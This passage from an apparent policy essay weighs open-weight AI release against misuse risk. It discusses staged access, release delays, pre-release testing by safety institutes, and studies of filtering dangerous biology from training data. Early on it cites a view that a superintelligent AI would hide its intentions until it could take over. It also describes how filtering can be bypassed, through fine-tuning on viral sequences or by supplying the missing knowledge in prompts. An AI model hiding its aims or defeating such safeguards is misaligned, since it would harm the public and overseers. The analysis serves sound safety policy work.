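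Alexander thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He thinks criminal hacking doesn't meet it, because although hacking might cause billions of dollars of damage, governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. He expects a similar warning in biology. Most non-state biological attacks have killed nobody, and AI would make them twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly. An anthrax attack by post might then kill two people instead of one, and governments would panic and ban the models.

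His strongest objection to his own argument is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempt between those two points. Suppose terrorists would make one AI-assisted attempt every two years on average, and models took six months to go from doubling the deaths to multiplying them by a thousand. If attempts are independent of each other, the chance of no attempt in those six months is:

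*e*^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78

Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more common as well as more deadly, and that hacking would alert people in any case. If attempts became four times as common, the chance of getting no biological warning would fall sharply, to about 37 percent, but that is still a considerable risk to take with a pandemic.

He underestimates how outdated a warning might be by the time it comes. If terrorists spent a year preparing with a model from 2026, their attack would come in 2027, when much stronger weights could already be public. A ban would then stop new releases but would not recall those weights. Investigators might not even learn that the terrorists had used a private copy of a model.

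The argument that defenders can prepare before open models catch up is much stronger for hacking than for pandemics. If developers keep using newer models to fix the software flaws an old open model can find, that model becomes less dangerous over time. People can't remove their vulnerability to a virus in the same way, so a model that could help cause a pandemic might stay dangerous for decades.

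It is too early to tell whether Alexander is right about politics. The break-in at Hugging Face, the large number of software flaws in October and the rise in AI-assisted attacks have not led to a ban in the United States or Britain. But none of these was clearly caused by open weights, and none was the kind of disaster he had in mind.

Alexander expects open weights to be banned eventually. He would still give them a chance, because an AI that runs on its user's own computer is the only kind that no company can restrict or take away.

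### Staged access, delay and testing

Instead of releasing a model to everyone or to no one, a developer can give selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Staged access slows overall progress only slightly, since the developer can keep working and the selected companies start using the model at once. But it can make it harder for new companies to enter the market. Most of the named companies in Anthropic's first group were large and established, and a young security company would struggle to compete with CrowdStrike if CrowdStrike had the better model months earlier. Developers could reduce this problem by reserving places for small companies. OpenAI has gone some way towards helping poorer defenders by offering a billion dollars in credits to groups such as water utilities, local governments and community banks.

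A developer can also sell access first and publish the weights later. Z.ai waited two weeks to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot waited twelve days with Kimi K3.1 Pro, although Moonshot isn't known to have done so for safety. Both delays are much shorter than the 43 days that organisations take to patch a typical flaw. A 90-day delay would be long enough, but it would roughly double the gap between open and closed models, which was about three months in Raschka's December comparison. In the meantime, startups could rent the model but couldn't modify it freely or run it on their own machines, and researchers who need the weights would have to wait.

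The 90-day delay would help progress in one way. No other company could host the model at a lower price during that time, so its developer would earn more to spend on the next one. But a developer that waits alone may lose users to a rival, and the delay may not improve safety if the rival publishes an equally dangerous model first.

Testing before release is useful only if someone acts on the result. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before the planned release of its weights, and Moonshot went ahead with the release, as TechInformed reported. The institutes had no power to stop it. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited which tests the institutes could run, so they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single benchmark.

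Mandatory testing would take a larger share of small developers' budgets. If thorough testing cost 2 million dollars, it would add 0.2 percent to a billion-dollar training budget but 20 percent to a 10-million-dollar one. A rule could exempt models that are clearly less capable than those already public. It would also have to cover derivative models somehow, because testing GLM-5.2 would have revealed little about GLM-5.3.

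### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, whereas training a model to refuse only makes it less likely to use what it has learned.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment on this, *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, then a small classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about biological threats, and their other abilities did not measurably decline.

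The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. The filtered models held up well against fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 training steps. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. But the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. An attacker could therefore get around the filtering by connecting such a model to a search engine, if the information is online.

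Later results are less encouraging. Anthropic's filter, tested in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), lowered accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed only a third of the model's advantage over guessing. *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (James Black and colleagues, 2025) examined Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences instead of text. Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. After Black and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sequences from 110 human viruses, it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and recovered a modest ability to recognise coronavirus mutations that evade immunity.

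The three experiments used different models and attacks, so their results don't contradict each other. They suggest that filtering works best when the dangerous text is easy to identify and hard for an attacker to replace. Nobody has shown that it works as well on frontier models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and a model that large might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

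Filtering training data is probably harder for hacking, because the same knowledge helps a model write secure software and break into insecure software. If Moonshot had removed enough hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to keep the model from learning how attacks work, a company in Hugging Face's position could not have used it to understand an attack.

Filtering biology knowledge out of training data would burden most users less. It adds little computing, though the developer has to decide what to remove before training begins. A startup building a customer service tool would never notice the difference, but one developing vaccines might need the knowledge that was removed. It could rent a closed model from a developer willing to vet the company, or try to train the knowledge back in, but the model's resistance to retraining would slow the startup as well as an attacker.
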